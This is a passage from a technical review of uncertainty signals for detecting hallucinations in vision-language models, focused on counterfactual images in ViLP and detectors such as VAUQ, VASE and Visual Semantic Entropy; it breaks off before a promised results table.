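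In that study, the model gave its verbalised confidence in a second pass, with its own answer in the prompt. A model that first answered "mouse" could use the picture better the second time and state a confidence of 20%. P(true) caught a confident error this way in Seifi and colleagues' example of the wool or metal door. The question may well mislead a model in both passes, but only experiments can show how often.

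The argument also applies only to errors that repeat the prior answer. If the model misreads the image, for example by calling the horse a donkey, it might be uncertain between the two animals, which would help detect the error, or it might be confident for reasons unrelated to the question.

Researchers could score the two kinds of error separately. AUROC is an average over pairs of wrong and right answers, so

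AUROC = w·A₁ + (1 − w)·A₂,

where w is the share of wrong answers that repeat the prior answer, A₁ is the AUROC for those errors and A₂ is the AUROC for the other errors, both measured against the same right answers. Suppose that a quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors were misreadings and that entropy detected them with an AUROC of 75%. The measured overall score of 48.4% would then imply a score of only 39.5% for errors that repeat the prior answer. A score near chance could therefore hide a signal that is misleading about exactly these errors. ViLP's published scores don't show how large w is, but on CounterCount's counterfactual images it was about three quarters.

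### How a signal could fall below chance

A model may be less certain when it answers correctly about a counterfactual image than when it wrongly repeats its prior, because the right answer has to compete with the prior answer, while the wrong one has little competition. The AUROC could then fall below 50%, but the entropy scores in Park and colleagues' tests are too close to 50% to confirm this hypothesis.

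A simplified model shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose only two answers are possible, the prior answer and the one that the image makes correct. The network gives each a logit, which is a raw score that the software then converts into a probability. Let d be the logit of the image's answer minus the logit of the prior answer. The probability of the image's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

so the most probable answer is right when d is positive and wrong when it is negative. The entropy is the same for d and −d. The table gives six invented items.

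| Margin d | Probability of the image's answer | Most probable answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | Wrong | 0.09 |
| −3 | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0.27 | Wrong | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | Right | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | Right | 0.48 |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | Right | 0.13 |

The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 33%. Reversing the sign of every margin would swap the right and wrong answers and raise the AUROC to 67%. Entropy can detect wrong answers on counterfactual images if the answer that matches the image usually wins by a wide margin and the prior answer wins only narrowly. It doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones when the margins are similar, and it makes wrong answers look more certain than right ones when the prior answer wins by more.

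A model can be uncertain even when its answer is right, as with Ortu and colleagues' picture of a wolf howling at the sun. LLaVA-NeXT gave "sun" only a slightly higher probability than "moon". Gemma 3 gave "sun" 44% and "moon" only 0.02%, so nearly all of the remaining probability went to other words. High entropy in a right answer therefore doesn't prove that the prior answer, here "moon", was competing with it.

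There is more systematic but less direct evidence in experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, a different team from the one behind VL-Uncertainty. They showed models a picture of, for example, a red square, with a text implying that the square was blue. They made some pictures harder by adding other shapes or covering part of the square. They made some texts harder by describing the colour indirectly, as that of a morpho butterfly's wings. For each item they measured the entropy of the model's answer from the text alone, H_t, and from the picture alone, H_v, and calculated

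ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v).

ΔH is negative when the model is more certain from the text than from the image. All six models followed the text less often as ΔH rose. The researchers also used the hidden states at each layer to determine what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. When LLaVA-1.6-7B was about equally likely to follow the text or the image, its leading answer switched between them an average of 1.43 times across the layers, compared with 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier.

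A ViLP question resembles a very easy text because it is designed to suggest the prior answer strongly. If the same pattern holds there, the model would follow the picture only when the picture is very clear, and often by a narrow margin. But a written statement differs from knowledge stored in the model, and Zhang and colleagues related the choice of source to entropies measured with each source alone, not to the entropy of the final answer.

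To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could record the logits of the right answer and the prior answer for every counterfactual item, then sort the model's responses into right answers, repeated prior answers and other errors. If the hypothesis is correct, margins should be larger for repeated prior answers than for right ones, and right answers should have higher entropy when the prior answer still has substantial probability. If right answers were uncertain mainly because of unrelated alternatives, as in Gemma 3's completion about the wolf, the hypothesis would be wrong even if the AUROC fell below 50%.

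### Does the network register the image when the answer is wrong?

A model might give the prior answer because it never registered the unusual detail, or because it registered the detail but the prior outweighed it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. The study tested ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 493 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact, such as a blue banana.

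They ran each model on the ordinary and the recoloured picture and measured the distance between the two hidden states at the last input token, where the model produces its answer. If a model answered "yellow" because it hadn't encoded the blue, this distance should be smaller when it gave the usual colour than when it gave the image's colour. The distances were about the same, with the average for the image's colour between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for the usual colour. In six models the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and in three of the other four the distance was larger when the model gave the usual colour.

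They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the colour from the hidden states. The probes' AUROC was already above 86% a tenth of the way through each network and above 99% by the middle. Their confidence was almost the same whichever colour the model went on to favour.

This is good evidence that the colour information is present, but the comparison may be less reliable than it looks. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues sorted the items by which colour had the higher logit, and for InternVL2-8B this was the image's colour on only 58% of them. Yet in another of their experiments, the same model was 83.6% accurate on 293 of these items. The model therefore probably answered many of the apparent failures correctly, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. The result also may not carry over to a detail such as a stapler in a crowded laboratory scene,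 because a colour that covers a whole object is about as easy to register as any visual detail.

To look for causes, the researchers used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states of every token in the recoloured run with those from the ordinary run, and between 60% and 84% of answers changed to the usual colour. Some change is almost inevitable, because the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received for the ordinary picture. Replacing the image and text tokens separately is more informative. Replacing only the image tokens changed 51% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%, so at that depth the colour information that determines the answer is still mostly in the image tokens.

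Across seven of the models, the average gap between the two logits at the final layer predicted how often the image's colour won (rank correlation 0.85), but the distance between hidden states did not (0.20). The first correlation is nearly circular, because the image's colour wins whenever the gap is positive. With only seven models, the second doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

If the information is present but overridden, it should be possible to strengthen it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this by shifting the hidden states in the direction that separates recoloured pictures from ordinary ones. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points at each model's best layer, but most of the errors remained.

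### Changing a few attention heads

Ortu and colleagues located the competition more precisely by studying attention heads, small units in a network's layers that each move information from some tokens to others. They picked the 20 heads that most strongly favoured the commonsense word and the 20 that most strongly favoured the word matching the absurd picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the picture's word gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with less than 30% for those that favoured the commonsense word and 22% for the average head.

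They then weakened the image-favouring heads' attention to the image and strengthened the other group's attention to the text. This raised the share of pictures for which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads in the same way had little effect. Suppressing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in photographs, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with common sense.

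This intervention makes a model say "moon" when the picture shows the sun, which is the kind of error that uncertainty signals miss. It could also test the below-chance hypothesis. Strengthening the intervention moves the answer from "sun" to "moon" while the picture and the sentence stay the same. Measuring the entropy at each strength would show whether the model is more certain when it follows the picture or when it follows common sense.

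In their colour test, Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed and changed the question from the visible colour to the usual one. They looked for attention heads that controlled which answer the model gave. Each of the five models had 8 to 24 such heads, less than 4% of its total. When they set the output of these heads to zero at the last token, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour changed. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge.

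The override works differently across models. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, a single head accounted for 60% of the effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 85.5% of the answers that the whole group of heads reversed could not be reversed by any single head. The result extended beyond colour, though less strongly. With 17 to 33 absurd scenes per model, the same procedure changed 38% to 59% of the answers about what is usual and 4% to 14% of those about the picture.

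This result is limited evidence about errors on counterfactual images, for two reasons. First, the researchers kept only items that a model answered correctly under both questions, between 73 and 212 of 467, which excluded every case where a model was asked about the visible colour and wrongly gave the usual one. Second, they chose the heads by comparing two questions, which favours heads that respond to wording. When they chose heads by comparing two pictures instead, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. Following the image is the more robust behaviour in these models, but it also depends on particular heads.

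### Evidence from ViLP itself

Long and colleagues provide the most direct internal evidence on ViLP. They ran models with and without the image and measured the distance between the two sets of hidden states at each layer. In the first half of the network, the distance was similar whether or not the image changed the model's answer. Beyond a certain layer, it grew much more for questions where the image did change the answer. That layer was around 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 60% of the way through Gemma 3 models of three sizes. The image influenced the later layers less on ViLP than on MMBench, a general test with less misleading questions.

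They also measured how much the output probabilities changed when they removed the image. On ViLP, larger changes correlated with correct answers, with rank correlations of 0.51 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.56 for InternVL3-8B. This fits the argument from the answer distribution, which assumes that the image changes the probabilities very little when a model repeats the prior answer. However, some correlation is unavoidable because a model will usually favour the prior answer without the image, so it can get a counterfactual item right only if the image changes the output.

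On ViLP, how much a model attended to the image was almost unrelated to whether it answered correctly (correlations of −0.04 and 0.07). In a small experiment, making Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend more to the image raised a measure of the image's influence from 0.038 to 0.144, but raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.3%. A stronger influence evidently doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right part of the image.

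### Confident errors about ordinary images

A model can also recognise the subject of an ordinary picture and still be confidently wrong about it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind VLMBias, asked four open models factual questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and other subjects. They counted a subject as recognised only if the model answered yes to its correct name and no to three wrong ones. One model recognised a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but answered that it came from the east coast of North America.

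For recognised subjects, standard uncertainty scores were little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Measured by area under the precision-recall curve, guessing scored 29.6% and a standard confidence score based on the answer's probability scored 30.0%. Even picking the best standard uncertainty method for each model, with semantic entropy among the options, gave only 31.4%. A simple classifier using the model's hidden states from before it began to answer reached 62.7%.

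The hidden states thus contained information about likely errors that the usual scores did not capture. Unlike those scores, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, and it may have learned which kinds of question these models get wrong. A classifier trained on the token probabilities reached 53.6%, so the probabilities also contained information that the standard scores did not capture.

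In 13% to 21% of the examples, depending on the model and the question set, the model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, and answered correctly once the question named the subject. It had both pieces of information but failed to combine them. Something similar may happen when a model detects that a banana is blue but answers "yellow", although the cause could be different, because the examples above had no familiar answer for the picture to contradict.

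### Following the image by default, yet failing on ViLP

In the studies of recoloured objects and absurd scenes, models usually answer from the image rather than from prior knowledge, which seems to contradict the results on ViLP. A single model can show both results, as Qwen2-VL-7B did.

The question's wording is one likely reason, and the experiments with attention heads suggest how it could have this effect. ViLP's question about viewing tiny organisms concerns a picture but reads almost like a definition of a microscope, so it may activate the heads that supply stored knowledge. Researchers could test this by switching off those heads while a model answers ViLP questions. If the answer then changed from "microscope" to "stapler", the same mechanism would explain both the ViLP results and the attention-head results.

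ViLP's scenes are also often more crowded than a picture of one recoloured object. But even on simple comparisons, a model can be less reliable than a high score implies. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" for pairs of objects, agreement with the original results dropped to between 48% and 54%, which suggests that models were partly responding to keywords.

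A model may not have a stable preference for images or text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence and found that their answers to the same conflict changed depending on whether the evidence came as text or as an image. The preferred source also changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence. The paper concludes that such a preference is better understood as a product of the test than as a fixed trait of the model.

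Entropy could therefore fail on ViLP and still work on recoloured objects. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests, the logit for the colour in the image exceeded the logit for the object's usual colour by 3.2 to 5.7 in LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 in InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT. If the gap is mostly small when the first two models make errors, entropy should detect those errors fairly well. It should do worse in the other two, where the gap is often small even for correct answers.

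Lietzow and colleagues propose pairing each kind of question with each kind of picture to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the image. For ViLP, this could mean keeping the stapler picture and asking "What is the scientist looking into here?" If the new wording raised both accuracy and the AUROC of entropy, the original question would be the main cause of the confident errors. If the model still answered "microscope" with low entropy, the cause would probably be the scene, with its scientist and microbes.

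## Can a signal test whether the image was used?

A detector can hide part of an image from the model and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. If the model gives "mouse" the same probability with most of the image hidden, the image probably had little effect on the answer. Park and colleagues built a detector on this idea, VAUQ (vision-aware uncertainty quantification), and tested it separately on ViLP's factual and counterfactual images.

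Several other methods, which can look similar to VAUQ, alter the image slightly, sample new answers and check whether they agree. Most of them treat a stable answer as a reason to trust the model, whereas VAUQ treats it as a reason to doubt the model.

### How VAUQ works

The calculation has four steps.

1. The model answers the question as usual, with greedy decoding, and the program computes the average token entropy of the answer, H(full).
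2. The program finds the image patches that received the most attention. For each patch, it adds up the attention from every token of the answer, across all the attention heads in a range of middle and later layers (10 to 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). It then selects the top K per cent of patches.
3. The program hides these patches by blocking the model's attention to them, which leaves the pixels unchanged. It keeps the words of the answer fixed and computes their average token entropy again, H(hidden).
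4. The rise in entropy is the Image-Information Score, IS = H(hidden) − H(full), and the final score is

score = H(full) − α × IS,

where α is a weight that the researchers choose. A higher score means a more suspect answer.

Suppose α is 0.6 and a model gives two answers, each with an initial entropy of 0.1. For the first, hiding the patches raises the entropy to 1.2, so the Image-Information Score is 1.1 and the final score is 0.1 − (0.6 × 1.1), or −0.56. For the second, the entropy rises only to 0.15, so the final score is 0.1 − (0.6 × 0.05), or 0.07. Token entropy alone can't separate the two answers, but VAUQ rates the second as more suspect because the model relied little on those patches.

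VAUQ is fast because the model generates no new answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it took 0.73 seconds per question, about a tenth of the time semantic entropy took. Like token entropy, it requires the token probabilities, but it also requires control over the model's attention, so it is practical only for models the user can run.

### Results on factual and counterfactual images

The table shows AUROC in per cent on ViLP for token entropy, the Image-Information Score and the combination of the two.

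| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B, factual | LLaVA-1.5-7B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, factual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 83.2 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 44.5 |
| Image-Information Score | 60.9 | 75.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| Combination (VAUQ) | 83.6 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 |

On counterfactual images, the Image-Information Score detects errors that entropy misses. The gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 48.4% to 75.2%, is far too large to be due to chance with 300 questions. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is smaller, and at 63.0%, the signal still ranks many wrong answers as safer than right ones.

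On factual images, combining entropy with the Image-Information Score works about as well as entropy alone, so the score adds almost nothing there. On counterfactual images, the combination does three to five points worse than the Image-Information Score alone, because entropy adds mostly noise. A user who knew that an image was counterfactual would get better results without entropy, but would also have little need for the detector.

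Park and colleagues also compared VAUQ with eight other signals on four tests. In each cell of the next table, the first number is VAUQ's AUROC and the second is the best AUROC among the other eight.

| Model | ViLP | MM-Vet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.0 / 63.7 | 81.5 / 82.3 | 77.8 / 75.1 | 73.2 / 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5 / 63.5 | 88.6 / 86.4 | 80.2 / 77.7 | 68.3 / 67.9 |
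| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1 / 61.3 | 78.3 / 76.6 | 68.0 / 65.0 | 69.8 / 69.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.2 / 67.4 | 75.8 / 75.7 | 77.2 / 74.5 | 74.7 / 73.7 |

VAUQ did best in 14 of the 16 cases, but its large margins are all on ViLP with the two LLaVA models, which date from 2023. On ViLP, it led by 2.8 points with the newer Qwen model and trailed VL-Uncertainty by 2.2 points with InternVL3.5-8B. On the three general tests, it never led by more than three points. However, the second-best signal varies from case to case, so VAUQ's consistency is an advantage.

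The gains on HallusionBench were also small. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ scored 67.0%, against 65.1% for VL-Uncertainty. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 74.3%, against 74.0% for semantic entropy, a lead too small to mean much.

### Does it matter which patches are hidden?

VisualCoT marks the region of each image that contains the evidence for the answer, so Park and colleagues could compare their choice of patches with an ideal one. The table shows the AUROC of the full score in per cent.

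| What the program hides | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parts of the image | 73.3 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| The whole image | 75.2 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| The patches with the most attention | 77.8 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| The marked evidence | 78.6 | 69.2 | 77.7 |

Hiding the patches chosen by attention works nearly as well as hiding the marked regions, so a better way of finding the evidence could add only about a point. Choosing patches by Grad-CAM, an older technique that uses gradients to find influential regions, gave slightly lower scores than attention on both VisualCoT and ViLP. Hiding patches at random scored only 3.7 to 5.3 points below the ideal choice, so most of the score's performance doesn't depend on hiding the right regions.

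Attention can still miss evidence. In one failure shown by Park and colleagues, the selected patches leave out some of the relevant objects in an image with several prominent ones. The model can then get the answer from the remaining patches, so its entropy may stay low and a well-founded answer may look suspect. ViLP's crowded scenes could cause the same problem.

### Settings chosen for each test

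VAUQ requires no training, but it needs labelled examples to choose the weight α and the share of patches to hide. Park and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 5 and chose both settings on held-out data, separately for each model and test.

| Model | ViLP | MM-Vet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.6, 60% | 0.6, 40% | 0.3, 60% | 1.2, 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.5, 20% | 0.4, 30% | 0.2, 60% | 1.2, 40% |
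| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.8, 80% | 0.1, 60% | 0.1, 50% | 2.0, 60% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5, 70% | 0.1, 50% | 0.1, 50% | 0.2, 60% |

With a weight of 0.1, the score is 1.1 × H(full) − 0.1 × H(hidden). This is close to plain token entropy unless H(hidden) varies much more between answers than H(full). Some of VAUQ's good results on general tests may therefore be mostly due to token entropy, but Park and colleagues don't report results for entropy alone on those tests.

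The weight matters even more for counterfactual images. Suppose a model correctly answers "horse" with an entropy of 0.4, because "mouse" still has some probability, and hiding the patches raises the entropy to 1.2. For the suspect answer in the earlier example, entropy rises only from 0.1 to 0.15. With a weight of 0.6, the right answer scores −0.08 and the suspect one 0.07, so they are ranked correctly. With a weight of 0.1, they score 0.32 and about 0.10, so the right answer looks more like a hallucination than the suspect one.

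A developer would normally choose the settings on ordinary images, because counterfactual ones are rare. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best weight is 0.1 on MM-Vet but 0.8 on ViLP, where half the images are counterfactual. A detector tuned on MM-Vet could therefore behave much like entropy on the images that VAUQ is meant to help with. Park and colleagues tested whether settings carry over using LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found that choosing them on MM-Vet lowered the CVBench result by less than a point (72.3% instead of 73.2%). But that model's best weight is 0.6 on both MM-Vet and ViLP. Testing whether the Qwen model's settings carry over from MM-Vet to ViLP's counterfactual images would be much more informative.

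### An answer can depend on the image and still be wrong

VAUQ measures whether hiding the image makes the model less certain, which differs from correctness in two ways.

A model can answer correctly without using the image, for example by guessing "mouse" for a picture of a mouse eating cheese. Hiding the image patches does not affect such an answer, so it looks ungrounded. This is probably why the Image-Information Score reached only 60.9% on factual images with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

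Separate AUROCs for factual and counterfactual images understate the problem. As with token entropy, if a model ignores the picture, its answer "mouse" gets the same VAUQ score whether the picture shows a mouse or a horse, so a threshold low enough to catch the wrong answer also flags the right one. The separate AUROCs don't compare these two answers, but a detector in everyday use would have to handle both. Most answers based on prior knowledge are right on ordinary images, so a strict threshold could cause many false alarms.

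An answer can also depend on the image and still be wrong. If a model mistakes the horse for a donkey, hiding the animal may make the model much less certain, and VAUQ then rates "donkey" as well grounded. Park and colleagues show a case where the model attended to the right part of the image and still answered incorrectly. The entropy term can help if the model was unsure between the two animals, but not if it was sure of "donkey".

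A third weakness is that the score measures change by entropy, which can stay the same when the answer changes. Suppose a model shown the horse gives "horse" a probability of 0.95, and with the patches hidden it gives "mouse" 0.95 instead. The answer depended on the image, but if the remaining probability is divided in the same way, the entropy is 0.23 both times and the Image-Information Score is zero. Such a switch is plausible on ViLP because its questions strongly suggest the prior answer. VAUQ's results suggest that a complete switch isn't the usual outcome, perhaps because the remaining patches lead the model to split its probability between the two answers.

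Measuring how far the probabilities move, rather than how much more spread out they become, would avoid this problem. In the example, 92% of the probability moves from one animal to the other. Long and colleagues used a measure of this kind and found that larger changes in the output were associated with correct answers on ViLP. Comparing such a measure with the Image-Information Score on the same answers would show how often entropy misses a switch.

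### VL-Uncertainty: blurring the image and rewording the question

VL-Uncertainty also changes the input, but for a different purpose. It computes semantic entropy with a different prompt for each sample. Zhang and colleagues make five increasingly blurred versions of the image and have a small language model reword the question five times, with increasing freedom. They pair the images and questions in order, from mildest to strongest change, and sample one answer to each pair. A language model groups the five answers by meaning, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the groups.

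Blurring the image and rewording the question should leave the correct answer unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues interpret a change of answer as a sign of doubt. But a model that ignores the picture of the horse and guesses from the question can answer "mouse" to all five pairs, and VL-Uncertainty then gives that answer the lowest possible uncertainty.

Rewording the question doesn't necessarily help either, because a good rewording of ViLP's question about viewing tiny organisms still suggests a microscope. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that VL-Uncertainty scored poorly on ViLP with three of the four models they tested. They don't explain why it did better with the fourth, InternVL3.5-8B.

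In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, VL-Uncertainty made more correct decisions than semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of ten models and four general benchmarks. They used a fixed entropy threshold of 1 instead of AUROC. Five answers can reach that threshold only if they have at least three different meanings, because a three-to-two split between two meanings has an entropy of only 0.67, or 0.97 with base-2 logarithms. At this threshold, the detector never flags a model whose answers are split between "horse" and "mouse".

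They also tested each kind of change separately, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions in MM-Vet. Without any changes, 72.5% of decisions were correct. Blurring alone raised this to 77.1% (10 more questions), rewording alone to 74.3% (4 more), and both together to 82.1% (21 more). Other amounts of blur or rewording, or a larger rewording model, gave between 73% and 78% on the same questions. The published settings may therefore suit these questions unusually well, and 82.1% probably overestimates how well this model would do on new ones.

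### VASE: comparing a mild change with a strong one

Choosing how much to alter the image is particularly difficult in medicine. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* that a weak alteration preserves the signs of disease, but a model that relies on the question may give the same answer anyway. A strong alteration, however, may change the answer only because it has destroyed the signs needed to answer correctly.

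Their solution, called VASE, uses both. The model answers several times about mildly altered versions of the image, and several times about a distorted one. The program groups all the answers by meaning and estimates two sets of probabilities over the groups, P for the mild versions and Q for the distorted one. It then computes the entropy of

softmax((1 + λ)P − λQ),

where λ is a weight, usually 1, and softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities by taking their exponentials and rescaling them. If an answer is just as likely with the distorted image, the subtraction reduces its lead over the alternatives and the entropy rises. If the answer becomes much less likely, its lead grows and the entropy falls.

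A simple example uses ten answers of each kind, with a weight of 1 and probabilities estimated by counting.

| Answers with mild changes | Answers with distortion | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 horse | 10 mouse | 0 | 0.19 |
| 6 horse, 4 mouse | 10 mouse | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 mouse | 9 mouse, 1 horse | 0 | 0.54 |
| 10 mouse | 10 mouse | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy is computed from the first column, so it can't distinguish the consistent "horse" in the first row from the consistent "mouse" in the third. VASE gives "mouse" the higher score, as intended, because distorting the image hardly changed that answer.

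The last row shows a gap in the method. When all twenty answers mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is zero whatever the weight. A model that always gives the prior answer therefore gets a lower score than one whose answer clearly depends on the picture. VASE can detect a strong language prior only if at least one sample gives a different answer.

In *UniVRSE*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the method from short answers to whole medical reports. They split each report into single claims, wrote a question for each claim, and computed the score for each question. They also tested the parts of the method separately on 200 questions about radiology images, using MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google.

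| Method | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 71.9 |
| With mild changes only | 71.9 |
| With the comparison to a distorted image only | 74.4 |
| With both | 76.3 |

The mild changes made no difference by themselves, which supports the first half of the dilemma. A moderate amount of noise worked better than less or more.

Across four sets of medical questions and three models, the method beat semantic entropy in 11 of 12 cases, but its average gain over all twelve was only about two points. In the published reviews of Liao and colleagues' earlier paper, one meta-reviewer questioned what the comparison shows, because a good vision encoder should be unaffected by small changes to an image. An answer that stays the same after such changes therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on language. The same objection applies to the distorted image if the distortion leaves the evidence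 visible.

### HEDGE: the same samples, three scores

*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared VASE with semantic entropy and RadFlag under matched conditions. Its testing framework, "hallucination estimation via dense geometric entropy", computes all three scores from the same sampled answers. RadFlag is the share of samples whose meaning differs from that of the model's original answer.

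The experiments used questions about radiology images and pictures from inside the digestive tract, with three models and four ways of asking for an answer. VASE did best in most of the strongest configurations. For example, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the digestive images, VASE reached 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for semantic entropy and 85.3% for RadFlag.

Whether VASE beat semantic entropy depended on the model. With MedGemma, it did so in every configuration. With LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, semantic entropy did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons that grouped answers by entailment. Many of the differences were only one or two points, which Gautam and colleagues think may be due to chance.

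They also varied the number of samples of each kind from 1 to 30, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the radiology questions. The scores improved little beyond 10 to 15 samples. With a single sample, semantic entropy was no better than guessing, because there was no other answer to compare. VASE scored between 59% and 75% with just one answer to the original image and one to a distorted version.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind VASE. With one answer from the original image and one from the distorted image, the formula gives zero if the two agree and a higher value if they differ. An AUROC above 50% therefore suggests that answers that changed under distortion were more often wrong. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning predicts this, but the comparison in VASE should count such a change in an answer's favour. The distortions were probably mild enough for a model that had read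 the image well to keep its answer. On counterfactual images, where wrong answers may be the most stable ones, the relationship could reverse. Neither *HEDGE* nor *UniVRSE* used images chosen to contradict expectations, so their results don't settle the question.

### Visual Semantic Entropy: changing only the image

Huy and colleagues object to any rewording of the question, because if a model is sensitive to wording, its answers will vary for reasons unrelated to the image. They tested this on ViLP by pairing every rewording of a question with every noisy version of its image and grouping the answers by meaning. For each group, they found the largest share of answers that came from one rewording and the largest share that came from one version of the image.

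With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average shares were 54.3% for rewordings and 38.8% for images. The share for rewordings was also higher with the three other models, though by less than three points with Gemma 3. The answers therefore tended to vary more with the wording than with the noise. This is partly because the noise was light, and heavier distortion would presumably have had more effect.

Their own method, Visual Semantic Entropy, keeps the question fixed and adds light random noise to the image. The model gives ten answers at a temperature of 1, each to a different noisy version. The program groups the answers and picks the most typical one from each group as its prototype. The uncertainty is

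U = Σ wⱼ wₖ d(pⱼ, pₖ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different groups, wⱼ is the share of answers in group j, pⱼ is its prototype, and d is the distance in meaning between two prototypes. If six answers are "horse" and four are "mouse", and the distance between them is 0.8, the uncertainty is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.38. Closer meanings, such as "bag" and "pouch", would give a lower value for the same split.

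The table compares the AUROC (%) of this method with that of standard semantic entropy. A-OKVQA and MM-Vet use ordinary images, while ViLP and VLMBias include counterfactual ones.

| Model | Method | A-OKVQA | MM-Vet | ViLP | VLMBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Semantic entropy | 70.2 | 71.6 | 53.5 | 72.8 |
| | Visual Semantic Entropy | 78.3 | 78.1 | 65.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | Semantic entropy | 73.2 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
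| | Visual Semantic Entropy | 77.8 | 77.8 | 66.5 | 77.6 |

The improvement on ViLP is large for the Qwen model but negligible for Gemma. Because Huy and colleagues pooled ViLP's factual and counterfactual images, the 65.0% figure may overstate how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones. That figure also isn't comparable with VAUQ's 64.1% for the same model, which was apparently calculated differently and covers fewer items.

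Most of the benefit comes from the noise. On A-OKVQA, adding noise to standard semantic entropy raised its AUROC by four to six points with three models, and the prototypes added at most two more. This conflicts with the MedGemma result, where mild changes alone didn't help. The alterations, models and kinds of image all differed, so the benefit of a mild change evidently doesn't carry over from one setting to another.

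Huy and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the noise depends on the relevant part of the image. They used a program that outlines objects to add noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer, or only to the rest of the image. The AUROC was 79.1% with noise on the relevant objects, 75.2% with noise on the rest of the image, and 78.3% with noise everywhere. Noise on the relevant objects worked best, but noise on the background still seems to help, since semantic entropy without noise scored 70.2% with the Qwen model.

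The most direct evidence about confident errors comes from wrong answers about ViLP's counterfactual images. Huy and colleagues estimated the model's certainty about the image itself by applying its output layer to the image tokens and measuring the entropy of the results. Where this entropy was low, semantic entropy was low too, even though every answer was wrong. Adding noise raised semantic entropy for these answers by an average of 0.16 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.09 with Gemma3-4B.

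Light noise can therefore make the model's answers vary on some confident errors that repeated sampling misses. But this analysis includes only wrong answers, and noise could raise the entropy of right answers by just as much. Also, if the model never used the image, adding noise to it should not change the answer. Separate AUROCs for the counterfactual images would show whether the method detects errors on them or just makes the model less consistent.

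### Detectors trained on labelled answers

A trained detector learns from examples which internal patterns accompany wrong answers, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a stable answer is a good sign. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, which uses the probability, entropy and hidden state of each answer token. It can also use the vectors for the image patches before and after the model converts them for its language part. A small network compresses each type of information into 64 numbers, weighs the types and produces a probability that the answer is wrong. The vision-language model doesn't change and doesn't have to generate extra answers.

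Training the detector requires labels for the particular model being tested, because different models make different mistakes. Tong and colleagues gave a larger vision-language model the image, the question, an existing reference answer and the tested model's answer. They used the larger model to classify the tested model's answer as agreeing with the reference, contradicting it or unverifiable, and counted the last two categories as hallucinations. People checked 100 examples from each dataset. Once trained, the detector needs neither the larger model nor reference answers.

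The table shows AUROC in per cent for two of the models, with 2,000 training examples from each dataset. Logistic regression is a much simpler trained classifier.

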